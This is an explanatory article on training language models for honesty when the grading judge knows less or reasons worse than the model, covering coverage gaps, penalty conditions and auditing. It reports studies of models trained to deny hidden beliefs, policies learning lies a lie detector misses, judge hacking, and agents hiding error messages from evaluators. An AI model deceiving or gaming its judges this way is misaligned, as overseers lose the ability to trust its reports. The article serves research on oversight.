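# Training a language model for honesty with a judge that knows less or reasons worse than the model

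## What it means for a judge to be weaker than the model it grades

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can do the scoring for some tasks, such as by comparing the result of a sum with an answer key or running tests on code. Most of what people want from a language model can't be scored this way, so a person or a second language model has to read the answers and judge them. This reader is called the judge, and its verdict determines the score, or reward. The model being trained is called the policy.

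Training on a judge's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the verdicts and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

A developer can train a policy to be honest by deducting reward whenever a judge rules that one of its statements is dishonest. This deduction is called an honesty penalty. A judge is weaker than the policy if it has less information, less knowledge or less reasoning ability on the task at hand. A weaker judge will get some rulings wrong, and the training algorithm treats those exactly like the right ones.

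### One training step

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy samples a group of answers, often eight, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average and reinforces the answers above it, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, describe. The difference is the answer's advantage:

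advantage of answer *i* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The standard version, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

Suppose someone asks in which year two countries signed an obscure treaty, and the policy samples four answers. Two give the right year, one gives a year the policy made up, and one says "I don't know." Suppose also that naming a year earns 1 point, saying "I don't know" earns 0.4, and the honesty penalty is 1.

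| Answer | Reward if the judge catches the invention | Advantage | Reward if the judge misses it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 1 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.15 |
| Right year, other wording | 1 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.15 |
| Invented year | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | +0.15 |
| "I don't know" | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.45 |

When the judge misses one fabricated answer, training goes from strongly discouraging fabrication to mildly encouraging it. The miss also lowers the advantage of the answer that admitted ignorance. The correct year affects the calculation only if the judge knows it. If the judge had given all four answers the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing about honesty from the question.

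### False statements and dishonest ones

The third answer in the example was both false and dishonest, but the example didn't separate these two faults. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. Checking for truthfulness therefore means comparing a system's statements with the world, while checking for honesty means comparing them with the system's beliefs.

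Suppose a policy is asked what the capital of West Germany was. The correct answer is Bonn. If the policy writes "Berlin" because it believes that's the answer, it has made an honest mistake. If it knows the answer is Bonn and writes "Berlin" to mislead, it has lied. A policy that believes the answer is Berlin and writes "Bonn" to deceive is also being dishonest, even though its answer is true.

Whether a language model believes anything is open to dispute, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model consistently gives to neutral questions as its belief. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by asking it to write a press statement that the truth would undermine, and compares its response with that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a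 rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty scores (−0.60). These models date from early 2025, and the correlations are little help in predicting how any particular successor will behave. They do show that a test of accuracy can't replace a test of honesty.

Evans and colleagues prefer standards for truthfulness to standards for honesty, partly because beliefs are hard to inspect. They also note that enforcing honesty could backfire. If training rewards both a false statement and agreement between statement and belief, the policy can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

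### What a judge can tell from the text

If a judge sees only the question about West Germany's capital and the answer "Berlin", it needs to know that the capital was Bonn to tell that the answer is wrong. To tell whether the policy lied or made a mistake, it also needs to know what the policy believed, because a lying policy and a mistaken one can both write "Berlin". A judge that doesn't know the capital has neither piece of information, so it can't distinguish a lying or mistaken policy from one that answered correctly.

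An answer key would fix only half of this. The judge could then penalise "Berlin" every time, but it would penalise honest mistakes and lies alike. The training would therefore push the model towards correctness, which may be a good goal but is different from honesty.

In practice, a judge that sees a statement is false can infer that the policy probably knew this too, if a model of that kind would be expected to know. Evans and colleagues base a standard on a similar idea, the "negligent falsehood", which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The judge's inference is reasonable while its knowledge roughly covers the policy's. Once the policy knows more, the inference fails, and the judge passes falsehoods it doesn't recognise (wrongful approvals) and penalises true and honest statements that look wrong to it (false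 alarms).

A judge that knows everything about the subject may still miss a lie, because some lies are about the model itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to act on a hidden belief about the user's gender and to deny having it. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one such model reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Almost any other chatbot would say the same, and it would be true, so a judge that saw only the final answer had no evidence of the lie. The model's private reasoning revealed it, but the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning shows the hidden belief.

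### Three ways of being weaker

The simplest way for a judge to be weaker is to have less information than the model it grades. For example, the model may be asked why a character in a story left home when it has read the story and the judge has not. In several tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the models arguing for an answer see the article, while the judge sees the question, two possible answers and whatever the arguing models quote. The same gap arises in training when an agent reports that it has saved a file and the judge sees only the report. The obvious remedy is to give the judge the missing information, though this can be expensive. *Learning What to Change* (2026), on training educational agents, gives the judge the saved files and the output of the agent's tools along with the conversation, so the judge doesn't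 have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

Missing knowledge is harder to give a judge, since someone must first notice what is missing. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions from memory or abstain, with other models as judges. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states because it didn't know this small area of geography. The policy trained under it then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. A developer who already has the right answers can avoid the problem altogether by giving them to the judge. In *TruthRL* (2025), the judge's prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction to treat it as true. The judge then only has to compare two texts, which a model that knows far less than the policy may do well.

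A judge can also have every relevant fact and still fail to see what follows. Bottman and Oblomkov's small logic puzzles illustrate this, although a program does the checking in their experiments. Suppose a puzzle gives two facts, p1 and p2, and rules saying that p1 and p2 together yield p3, and that p3 yields p4. Then p4 follows. If one symbol is changed so that p4 requires p6, which nothing supplies, p4 no longer follows, even though the puzzle looks almost the same. The real puzzles involve 20 such symbols and proofs two or three steps deep, and a judge that loses track of the steps will find a broken proof as convincing as a sound one. Longer proofs in mathematics raise the same difficulty, and fewer people can catch the mistakes.

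A judge can know less than the model it grades, reason less well, or both. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) notes that withholding information lets an experimenter use the most capable model available as the judge, which then lacks only the text. In that study, letting two models argue before the judge helped when the judge lacked the text but not when it only reasoned less well, so results from one kind of gap are weak evidence about the other.

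Other experiments combine several gaps between judge and model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used judges that score lower than the debating model on general benchmarks, which mix knowledge with reasoning and much else. Which of the two is weaker can also change during a training run. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues started with a policy slightly worse at the task than its judge, but the policy soon overtook the judge during training.

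### Why developers use weaker judges

A weak judge can be replaced with a better one or with a program that checks answers, but many tasks have no exact checker. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers among them. Even for code, as Bottman and Oblomkov point out, tests can show that a program is wrong but can't show that it is right, so a reward based on tests rewards the verdict "correct" on every faulty program the tests miss.

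Human judges are slow, and they too are often weaker than the model. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). No one can read that much at the speed training requires. To illustrate subjects beyond any human judge, Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer asked whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

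Strong model judges are expensive to run. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the strongest ones are accurate because they assess each answer at length and do so many times over, so judging accounts for much of what a training step costs. That cost grows with every answer in every group. A smaller judge returns verdicts faster, so the developer can collect more of them.

Whatever its budget, a developer training its most capable model yet has no stronger finished model of its own to use as a judge, so its best judge is a model from the previous generation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current systems to provide the reward for training the next ones, and describe this as their best guess about how AI development will go. If they are right, frontier models will normally be trained with judges weaker than themselves.

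### Sandwiching

A judge's mistakes are hard to study when nobody can check the answers, so researchers usually use tasks that experts can check. Ajeya Cotra proposed this idea in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. The model's ability sits between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know too little to check the model reliably, try to get good work out of it without help from experts. At the end, the experts assess how well the non-experts did. In the paper's example, people with no medical training would try to get a model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors would then assess the result.

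In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers in place of the experts. Some were specialist exam questions. Others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read, though reading it in full takes 15 to 30. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

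The samples are small, with 100 questions per task and four people's results for each. The researchers also left out a fifth person in each group, which follows from the design, although it sounds like convenient trimming. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others, and did better than the model. Someone who outperforms the model is not a weaker judge of it, so an experiment has to compare its participants with the model before it can claim to study weak judges.

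Later work often replaces the non-experts with a weak model, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did in 2024 to cut costs and work faster. In training, the weak judge supplies the reward, and the experimenter uses the ground truth only to measure what the policy has learned. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, uses the same approach.

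An answer key, though, records what is true, not what the policy believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling an example as strategic deception requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals, and that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Cooney and colleagues found the same shortage among seven families of models that others had trained to behave deceptively. For most of the families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Most experiments with weaker judges score correctness, which is much easier to assess. Their results bear on honesty only where there is separate evidence of what the policy believed.

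## Measuring which claims the judge can check

A developer can find where a judge fails by testing it on statements that someone has already checked. The most important result is the judge's coverage, the share of the policy's dishonest statements that it catches. Coverage can be high for one kind of claim and close to zero for another, so the developer needs to measure it separately for each kind. A coverage gap is a kind of claim on which the judge catches few or no dishonest statements, so a policy loses almost no reward for lying in claims of that kind.

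### Testing the judge before training

The developer first collects statements from the policy and sorts them by kind and difficulty. A coding assistant, for example, makes claims about what a file contains, whether the tests passed, why a bug occurred and how a program will behave under heavy use. The categories should be narrow because a judge may do poorly on only a narrow kind of claim. At their strictest setting, the judges that Yue and Vance tested accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of those about the capitals of former states.

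Next, the developer needs cases with known answers. These can come from answer keys, from experts or, when an agent describes its own actions, from logs. To separate lies from mistakes, the developer also needs evidence of what the policy believed. The MASK benchmark, for example, uses the policy's answers to neutral questions. Most published tests lack this evidence, so they measure how many errors a judge catches, not how many lies.

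The developer then runs the judge on these cases with the prompt and settings that training will use, and records coverage and false alarms for each kind. The settings matter because many judges return a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold that turns it into a verdict. One of Yue and Vance's judges gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was 0.98, so the answer received no reward.

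Coverage and false alarms should be reported together, since a change that raises one often raises the other. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that used a record to check whether documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they otherwise caught. When they were warned that the record was incomplete, or the record was given less authority, three of the four judges caught most of those faults again, but their false alarms also returned. The samples were small (24 pairs of cases). A developer who recorded only coverage would have thought the warning had fixed the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes a judge by both rates, and its method can estimate them separately for different parts of a test set.

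Figures from categories with few cases are unreliable. A judge that catches a quarter of the lies in a category will still miss all of them in a sample of ten about 6% of the time, so a developer needs dozens of dishonest cases in a category before concluding much from it.

False alarms are easier to look for than missed lies. Yue and Vance suggest collecting the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time it is asked, running the judge on them, and counting the rejections for each kind of answer. If the judge rejects most answers of one kind, the policy will probably learn to stop giving them. This method needs no answer key, but a policy can be consistently wrong, and they offer an audited sample as an alternative. They also recommend breaking down refusals by kind after training, because the overall accuracy and refusal rate can look normal even when the policy has stopped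 answering a whole category.

The developer also asks the judge the same questions without showing it the policy's answers, and compares the judge's accuracy with the policy's on each kind of question. The developer then repeats the test on later checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training.

### Why one accuracy figure hides the gap

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are dishonest. The judge can check the subject matter of 120 of the dishonest claims and catches 90% of them. It can't check the other 80 and catches only 5% of those. For simplicity, assume it never flags an honest claim. The developer trains the policy with a penalty for dishonesty, then collects another 1,000 claims from it and runs the same judge on them.

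| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest claims the judge can check | 120 | 10 |
| Of these, caught (90%) | 108 | 9 |
| Dishonest claims it can't check | 80 | 100 |
| Of these, caught (5%) | 4 | 5 |
| All dishonest claims | 200 | 110 |
| All flags | 112 | 14 |
| Overall coverage | 56% | 13% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 91.2% | 90.4% |

Dishonest claims have fallen by a little less than half, from 200 to 110, but flags have fallen eightfold, so a developer who only counts flags may conclude that dishonesty has almost disappeared. Overall coverage has dropped from 56% to 13%, although the judge is as good as before, because most of the remaining dishonest claims are of the kind it can't check.

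The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show the problem either. It hardly changes, because most claims are honest and the judge is counted as right when it passes them. After training, a judge that passed every claim without reading it would be right 89% of the time, almost as often as this one. The separate figures for each kind, 90% and 5%, would have shown the problem before training began.

### When checking is easier than solving

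A judge can sometimes check an answer it couldn't have found. Suppose the policy says that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives the factors 83 and 97. Finding the factors takes some searching, but the judge can check them with one multiplication. If the policy supports a claim about a long contract with a quotation, the judge can search the contract for those words, though it still has to decide whether they support the claim.

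A judge given only a final answer may have to derive the answer itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models solve various tasks with how well they check other models' solutions. Sudoku was among the tasks where checking was easier relative to solving, since a judge can compare a completed grid directly with the rules. There is no such shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) or a recalled fact.

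Difficult mathematics seems to fall in between. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems at the limit of what models can do, then judged each step of their own work. The share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. This is a modest result, because a judge that approved every step would be right about as many steps as were written correctly. The models were also checking their own work, so we can't infer how a weaker model would have done.

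When judges have no shortcut for checking an answer, they do worst on questions they can't answer themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared model judges' verdicts with those of human annotators. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed with the annotators much less often on questions the judges had answered incorrectly than on those they had answered correctly. Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person removed much of this difference.

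Giving a judge a reference answer doesn't ensure that the judge will follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference for a different answer and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead of the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge already believed. This limits how much references can help weaker judges, who need them most on questions where the reference contradicts their beliefs.

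Seeing the policy's answer can also mislead a judge that would have got the question right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied this with school mathematics problems. A judge told to recompute the answer with the policy's answer in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%.

A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an identical answer can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Zhou turns this into a limit:

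wrongful approval rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Both quantities refer to the questions the policy gets wrong. In Zhou's experiment, the judge solved about 93% of these, so the limit was 7%. The judge did this well because Zhou made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. If a judge can solve only 40% of such questions, the limit rises to 60%, which gives little protection.

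The method also produces false alarms, since the judge rejects a correct answer whenever its own answer is wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found signs of this in judges that wrote out their reasoning. As problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, while their ability to spot wrong ones showed no consistent trend. On the hardest problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms.

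### How long the results stay valid

A measurement made on one model's answers may not hold for the next model's. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this with nine models whose answers they could check. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the four weaker models answered 17% to 26% correctly and the five stronger ones 42% to 50%. The weaker models were mostly older, so the experiment imitates a developer using last year's judge on this year's models.

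For each test, the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. They trained each of three judges with three methods on pairs from the weaker models. All nine resulting judges were less accurate on pairs from the stronger models than on pairs from the weaker ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training instead on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points.

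Some of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, not from the strength of the answers. When the researchers trained judges on the stronger models' answers, eight of the nine did worse on the weaker models' answers, although these drops were generally smaller. Judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points, so a developer who tests a judge on the questions it was trained on will overestimate it. The tests measured correctness. Picking the better of two answers is easier than judging one alone. Judges can do worse than chance against much larger models that try to deceive them.

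A policy also changes during training, in response to the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept each judge fixed while training small models on school mathematics, and tested the policy on the same 200 held-out problems every five or ten steps. In one pairing, a judge with 3 billion parameters graded a policy with half a billion. Over 150 steps, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy on the same problems fell from 33% to 25%.

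In Wang's experiment, the judge approved 27% of wrong answers at the start of training and 86% late in training, even though it was six times the policy's size. This is worse than the invented example, where coverage stayed the same for each kind of claim and only the mix of claims changed. In Wang's experiment, coverage fell within one kind of problem. A developer can't predict this from a test before training, so they need to test the judge on new cases from later checkpoints.

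### How many human labels a judge can save

Each of these tests needs new ground-truth labels from experts, who are slow and expensive. To save time and money, a developer can have experts check a small random sample and let the judge grade a much larger one. The small sample shows how far off the judge's verdicts are on average, and the developer corrects the large sample's result by that amount.

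Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can save. They consider estimating how often a model is right, when each answer is either right or wrong and the judge's verdict is too. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. With the judge's help, each expert label can do the work of at most this many labels:

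1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem covers a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so however many verdicts the judge gives, it can at most halve the number of expert labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

The limit makes sense because such a judge is weak. If the model is right on 90 of 100 answers, a rule that approves every answer is right 90% of the time. A judge that is right no more often than that can still be informative, depending on which mistakes it makes. If it catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, the formula gives 1.8. If it catches five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, it is still right 90% of the time, but the formula gives only about 1.25. In the invented 1,000-claim example, the result falls from 2.0 before training to 1.1 afterwards, so the judge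 saves almost nothing when the developer most needs to know what errors remain.

Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were often well below the limit. They tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities increased the savings somewhat, but they stayed below a factor of two when a model judged a stronger one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

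The theorem assumes that the experts' sample is random and that the correction gives the right answer on average. Sampling separately from different kinds of claim can help, but in the researchers' tests it rarely reduced the sample needed by more than half either. Larger savings are possible where checking is much easier than solving, because the judge may then be right more often than the model. The theorem concerns measurement and doesn't limit what a policy can learn from a weaker judge's rewards.

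Comparing checkpoints by the judge's verdicts, without expert labels, can rank them in exactly the wrong order, as Dorner and colleagues show for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own, and every checkpoint gets right all the questions that the judge gets right. Any further question a checkpoint gets right must then be one the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks the correct answer as a mistake, and the best checkpoint receives the lowest score.

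### Sending unclear cases to a stronger judge

Adding more judges of the same strength doesn't help much if they have the same gaps. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers and found that when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former capitals.

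A stronger judge can fill gaps that these judges share, but using it on every answer is expensive. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it only where it is most likely to matter. A fast reward model, trained on people's preferences to score answers, compares pairs of answers and estimates its uncertainty about each comparison. The uncertain pairs go to a stronger language model that reasons before giving its verdict, and the reward model decides the rest. On benchmarks for reward models, this worked significantly better than sending randomly chosen pairs to the stronger judge at the same cost. It also improved RLHF results.

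This method can fail because a judge can be confident and wrong. In one of Wang's examples, the policy had to add 5, 8 and 28 drawings and wrote 31 instead of 41. The judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1, so a system that forwards only doubtful cases might well not have forwarded it. A developer who has measured coverage can also forward every claim of the kinds the judge checks badly, however confident the judge is. They can forward a random sample of the other claims too, to find gaps that the tests missed.

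All of this requires a stronger judge, which a developer training its most capable model may not have. Human experts can judge some of the unclear cases, but when they can't check a claim either, the developer has no one else to ask.

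## Setting rewards for claims the judge cannot check

The training algorithm needs a reward for every answer, so the developer has to choose one even for claims that neither the judge nor an expert can check. A bad choice can leave the model less honest than it was before training, and the developer can sometimes work out in advance which rewards will do that.

### How large the penalty must be

Training favours lying whenever lies earn more reward on average than honest claims. The short derivation below, which is original and not a published result, gives the condition for avoiding this.

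Suppose that a lie earns *g* more than the truth before any penalty, perhaps because it looks more helpful, and that the honesty penalty is *L*. The judge catches a lie with probability *q*, which is its coverage for that kind of claim, and penalises an honest claim with probability *f*. Compared with an unpenalised honest claim, a lie then brings *g* − *qL* on average and an honest claim brings −*fL*. Honesty pays better only when

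*L*(*q* − *f*) > *g*

With *g* = 1 and false alarms on 10% of honest claims, the penalty has to be this large:

| Share of lies caught (*q*) | *q* − *f* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | more than 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | more than 20 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | no penalty works |

In the last row, the judge penalises honest claims twice as often as lies, so a larger penalty makes lying more attractive. A lie scores 1.05 points more than an honest claim when the penalty is 1, and 2 points more when it is 20.

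The middle row isn't much more useful to a developer. With a penalty of 20, false alarms reduce the reward for an honest claim by 2 points on average, twice what a lie gains, so the policy may score higher by avoiding such claims or hedging until the judge has nothing to penalise. The true difference could also easily be zero or negative, because with 100 honest and 100 dishonest test cases, the standard error of the measured difference of 0.05 is itself nearly 0.05.

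*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The outcome depends on how often the checker accepts right answers minus how often it accepts wrong ones. Those rates are 1 − *f* and 1 − *q*, so the difference is again *q* − *f*. If it is positive, the checker's errors mainly slow learning, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the change at the predicted point. In this model all the reward comes from the checker, so *g* is zero. Where lies earn extra reward from another source, a positive difference isn't enough, and the penalty must also be large.

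A developer who knows a checker's error rates can also adjust the reward for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correction that makes the reward right on average. If a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, any such correction for a yes-or-no judge must make the rewards for the two verdicts differ by 1/(*q* − *f*) points. In the middle row that difference is 20 points, the same as the smallest workable penalty, so the correction has the same problem. It also needs up-to-date error rates. Cai and colleagues estimate the rate of false rejections during training through an appeals process, but appeals against rejections don't reveal wrongful approvals.

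### When the policy learns which lies get through

The inequality assumes *q* is fixed. A policy that tries many answers can learn which lies the judge misses and tell more of those, which lowers *q* during training.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether this happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. A lie detector examined a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) and flagged suspicious replies for a careful reviewer. The other replies went to a cheaper reviewer, who preferred the lie. Both reviewers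 were simulated. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

In the inequality, *g* is 1 and *L* is 3, and the careful reviewer removes the false alarms. If the detection rate stayed fixed, honesty would earn more reward on average once the detector caught more than a third of lies. Yet policies trained with GRPO became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, with more than 85% of their replies deceptive in the worst cases. These policies had learned to produce lies that the detector missed, and each such lie earns 2 points however good the detector is on average.

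Policies usually stayed honest when the detector caught about 90% of lies or more. They also usually stayed honest with a detector that caught only about 70%, if training strongly penalised drifting away from the starting model (KL regularisation). Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, gave deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO never tests the policy's own lies against the detector during training, so the policy has much less chance to learn which ones go undetected. Cundy and Gleave recommend all three measures, along with a second detector kept out of training to catch a policy that has adapted to the first.

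The largest of their models had 8 billion parameters, and all of them had already had some honesty training. The 70% figure would probably differ on another dataset. The researchers also doubt that developers of frontier models could use such strong regularisation. They counted a reply as deceptive if it contradicted information the model had just been given. This makes an innocent mistake less likely than in a test of memory, but it doesn't measure what the model believed.

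*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that when a fixed, imperfect checker supplies the reward, a developer can't in general detect such a shift from the training data alone. The rewards and answers seen during training aren't enough to reveal the wrong answers that the checker accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct answers too. The paper's remedy is to audit some of the answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. If the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward for errors, accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common. Audits can't help with claims that nobody can check, though.

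### What to do with a "cannot tell" verdict

A judge that has to answer yes or no will guess about claims it can't check. Letting it answer "cannot tell" makes those claims easy to find, but the developer still has to decide how to reward them. The developer can leave them unpenalised, penalise them in full, or give them part of the reward for a verified claim.

If the judge answers "cannot tell" as often for honest claims as for lies, each of these treatments changes the average reward for both by the same amount, so none of them can give an honest claim a higher reward than a lie of the same kind. They do affect whether the policy makes such claims and whether it supports them.

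In an invented example, a verified claim earns 1 point, a rejected one earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The policy can make a bare claim, which the judge can't check, or add evidence, which the judge accepts 70% of the time. These are the average rewards:

| What the policy writes | No penalty | Full penalty | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim, true or invented | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
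| True claim with evidence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "I don't know" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With no penalty for claims the judge cannot check, the policy gets the most reward by stating a claim without evidence, and it loses no reward by inventing one. With a full penalty, the policy does best to supply evidence. When it has none, it does best to say "I don't know" even if it could answer correctly, so the developer loses correct answers that the judge cannot check. In an extreme case, Yue and Vance's policy stopped answering questions about former capitals because its judge rejected correct answers.

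With a partial reward of 0.5 for claims given without evidence, the policy still earns more by providing evidence. But when it has none, making a claim earns more than saying "I don't know", so the policy has a reason to make things up. Cutting the partial reward to 0.3 would stop the invented claims, but it would also stop the policy from making true claims it has no evidence for, because the judge can't tell the two apart.

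The choice therefore depends mostly on whether a true claim can come with evidence. In the logic puzzles that Bottman and Oblomkov used, either verdict can come with evidence. When they rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, the policies stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. But no test can prove that a program is correct. If the claim "this program is correct" never earned a reward, a policy would have no incentive to make it, even when it was true.

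### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

People who rate an AI system's work rarely mark it "cannot tell". They guess at what they didn't see, and that guess determines how the missing evidence affects their rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a model learns from such ratings through RLHF.

In their theory, an agent carries out a task and the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. The evaluator considers everything that could have produced this log, gives each possibility a probability, and rates the log by the average value. RLHF then learns how good the work looks to the evaluator, which may differ from how good it is. The evaluator overestimates some pieces of work and underestimates others, and for any policy

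apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

If the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not the one that is truly best, it looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its apparent value is higher relative to its true value. By the equation, the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation rises and makes the policy look better. They call it overjustification when underestimation falls but the policy does worse work because it puts effort into making a good impression. Their theorem says that at least one must occur if the same events always produce the same observation and neither policy is best by both standards.

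Both failures appear in their examples of an agent installing software. In the first, the agent can add a short command that discards error messages. When a package is missing from the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, they rate an empty log above an error message, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation, RLHF teaches the agent to print the detailed log anyway.

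Trusting an empty log works like leaving "cannot tell" unpenalised, while being suspicious of it works like adding a penalty. In simulations of the first example, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. The simulations of the second example also matched the prediction, with four exceptions.

If the developer knew exactly how the evaluator guesses, they could account for this when learning from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the ratings didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the ratings show only an average value for the two behaviors, however many are collected. In practice,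 nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs precisely enough to use this method as described.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator. A policy can show deceptive inflation without having any beliefs about its own work, so the theorem doesn't establish that the policy is lying in Evans and colleagues' sense.

### When a bluff earns more than an honest attempt

Lang and colleagues show the direction of the incentive, but a developer also needs to know which rewards will make a real training run go wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov found a simple rule that predicts this fairly well in small experiments.

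In their programming task, the model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. The answer "correct" earns *b* points without any check. The answer "buggy" must include an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* points if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. When the program has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while "buggy" is an honest attempt that earns *r* with some probability *p*. The researchers measured *p* before training as the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepted. The logic puzzles work the same way. The bluff is to claim without proof that a conclusion follows, and the honest attempt is to say that it doesn't follow and list everything that does.

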